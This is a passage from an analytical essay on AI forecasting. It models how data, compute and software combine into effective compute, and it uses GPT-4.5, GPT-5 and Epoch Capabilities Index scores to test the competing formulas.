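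Gains from data could plausibly slow, because developers can improve a fixed web crawl only so much. They could also speed up. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that many past improvements came from training on different data and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do. New data sources, such as RL environments, could also speed up gains.

A new source of data might also cause a single jump. If data is a separate multiplier, a one-off tenfold gain brings the million-fold date forward by 11 months, and growth then returns to its old rate. If data and compute are complements, the benefit of abundant data is limited, as is the harm of a shortage. Once data is plentiful, compute becomes the scarce input, so even unlimited data would bring the date forward by only about eight months.

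These results depend heavily on the inputs. If gains from data stop, the million-fold gain takes between 6.4 and 9.1 years under the separate multiplier, using the earlier range of 29% to 88% for data's share of the software gain. Data matters more when software progress is faster. With Ho's guess of tenfold a year and the same 65.5% share, ending the gains from data delays the million-fold gain from 3.7 years to 6.3.

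The forecast is even more sensitive to ρ when data and compute are complements. With ρ at −0.05 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.95), effective compute still reaches a million-fold gain in just under ten years. With ρ at −0.1 (an elasticity of 0.91), it levels off at about 240,000-fold. So to predict a date, a forecaster who knows that data and compute are complements would still need a much better estimate of ρ than anyone has.

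The data term might keep growing even after the supply of data stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues include data among the possible bottlenecks in their model of AI progress, but they also cite the argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a model learn more from the same data. In the formula, Z would keep growing because each token became more useful. However, the study behind this argument can't separate the effects of better learning from those of better text. If the past gains came from better text, they are weak evidence that Z would keep growing once developers can't improve the text any further.

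### Why the record fits all three

In the worked example, X and Z both grow twelvefold in a normal year, so effective compute also grows twelvefold, whatever the values of s and ρ. A forecaster could learn nothing about either parameter from such a period, even with perfect records. Real inputs haven't grown in such exact proportion, but compute, data and software have all risen together for more than a decade.

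To separate the effects of the inputs, researchers need cases where one input changed and the others didn't. These cases are rare at the frontier, partly because developers never released a very large model trained on old data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out. Developers with the most compute have also often had the best software. Gundlach and colleagues add that measured progress depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison.

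Data quality has no agreed unit either. Researchers can express it as a compute-equivalent gain, but that measures data by its effect. If they define Q as whatever raises scores at fixed compute, Q raises scores by definition, and no evidence could contradict the formula. The unit also affects ρ. If one analyst's index of data is the square of another's, the first analyst's data term will have half the ρ for the same relationship. A value of −0.2 therefore means little until researchers agree on how to measure data.

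The leading developers don't publish their datasets, so outsiders can't build such an index. Outsiders also don't know how much developers spend on each input. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns.

A similar attempt with better-measured inputs also had trouble. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the records of four AI firms to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When compute is measured directly, the elasticity is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. When compute is measured by the number of frontier-sized experiments it can support, the elasticity is −0.10, which isn't statistically different from zero and implies that neither can replace the other. The paper says it isn't obvious which version is correct. A similar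 estimate for data would be even harder to make, because data is harder to count than people and chips.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the capabilities index

OpenAI's recent models offer a partial test, because they improved while their training compute probably fell. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each earlier generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

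The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, with a 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it.

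The frontier moved by less than the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 was never at the frontier. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 142.7 two months before GPT-4.5 was released. GPT-4 and o3 make a better comparison. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and o3, released two years later, scores 147.1, although Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

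More pretraining compute still raised benchmark scores. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how scores rise with pretraining compute across eight Llama 3 models, then uses that relationship to predict GPT-4.5's scores from GPT-4's. It finds that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, did as well as predicted or better. Developers had also found ways to improve smaller models for far less money.

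Epoch AI's main explanation is reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that new post-training methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth, though the figure varies between benchmarks. In its illustration, $2 million of post-training on a $20 million base model matches the performance that had taken $200 million of pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has since found evidence that fits this explanation. Progress sped up on three of four measures, and those three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Recent RL training hadn't focused on that setting. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its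 trend could easily go undetected.

Reasoning models also use more compute at run time, writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pairs of related models on the index give an idea of how much training and thinking add together:

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |

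The models in each pair are the same size and were released by the same developer within about a month of each other, so their pretraining should be much the same. If the gain from reasoning was similar at OpenAI, it accounts for about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pairs don't separate the gain due to RL from the gain due to run-time compute. Epoch AI has the same difficulty separating them in the overall trend, because developers began to scale up both in the same few months.

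Better pretraining, through algorithms or data, could explain some of the rest. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion of METR's time horizons, one participant notes that the faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that it includes several models without long reasoning. The index shows a similar pattern. Its best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then almost 8 more by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score is about as large as that rise, so the timing is weak evidence at best. The experiments on data and algorithms published since then don't include these models.

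A lack of data may also have limited GPT-5's post-training. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't scale post-training further because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments or the post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. If data was the main limit, OpenAI had compute that it couldn't put to good use until it had more tasks, as the complement formula would predict. The recent experiments by He and colleagues support the idea that new tasks raise capability at fixed compute, though only in very small runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this was true of GPT-5, because the company hasn't published the tasks it used.

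Attributing the gain to RL doesn't exclude data either, since RL needs both tasks and compute for the attempts. Differences between fields are also hard to explain with a single figure for effective compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Different training data could produce that pattern, as could different choices about which skills to train.

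GPT-5 is therefore good evidence against forecasting capability from the size of the final training run alone. It doesn't rule out any of the three formulas, because each allows software or data to make up for less compute. It is also consistent with a forecast based on a developer's total R&D compute, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues use total R&D compute in their forecast, but they assume in their main equation that training takes a constant share of it, which probably wasn't true for GPT-5.

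### When compute alone is enough

A forecaster can safely leave data out if it keeps pace with compute. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* considers this likely until 2030.

A forecast can also safely leave data out if data adds a steady gain each year regardless of compute, because the gain is then part of the trend in A. Under these conditions, even a trend line with no inputs can work well. Epoch AI's line, fitted to index scores up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, close to Astra's 166.

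These two conditions give the same forecast until compute growth changes. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year and the gains from data continue at their own steady rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the million-fold gain takes 7.7 years. If the gains from data slow in proportion to compute, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and the same gain takes 9.6 years. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect compute growth to slow. It estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

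If data is a separate multiplier, halving compute's growth in this way causes about as long a delay as a complete stop in data gains (7.7 years compared with 7.8), so a forecaster who uses that formula should worry about both. If data is instead a complement to compute, with ρ = −0.2, a stop in data gains is much worse because effective compute then has a ceiling.

The choice of formula also matters more in longer forecasts. If gains from data stopped today, progress after one year would be about three and a half months behind a compute-only forecast under the separate multiplier, and four months behind under the complement. After five years, it would be a year and a half behind under the multiplier and almost three years behind under the complement.
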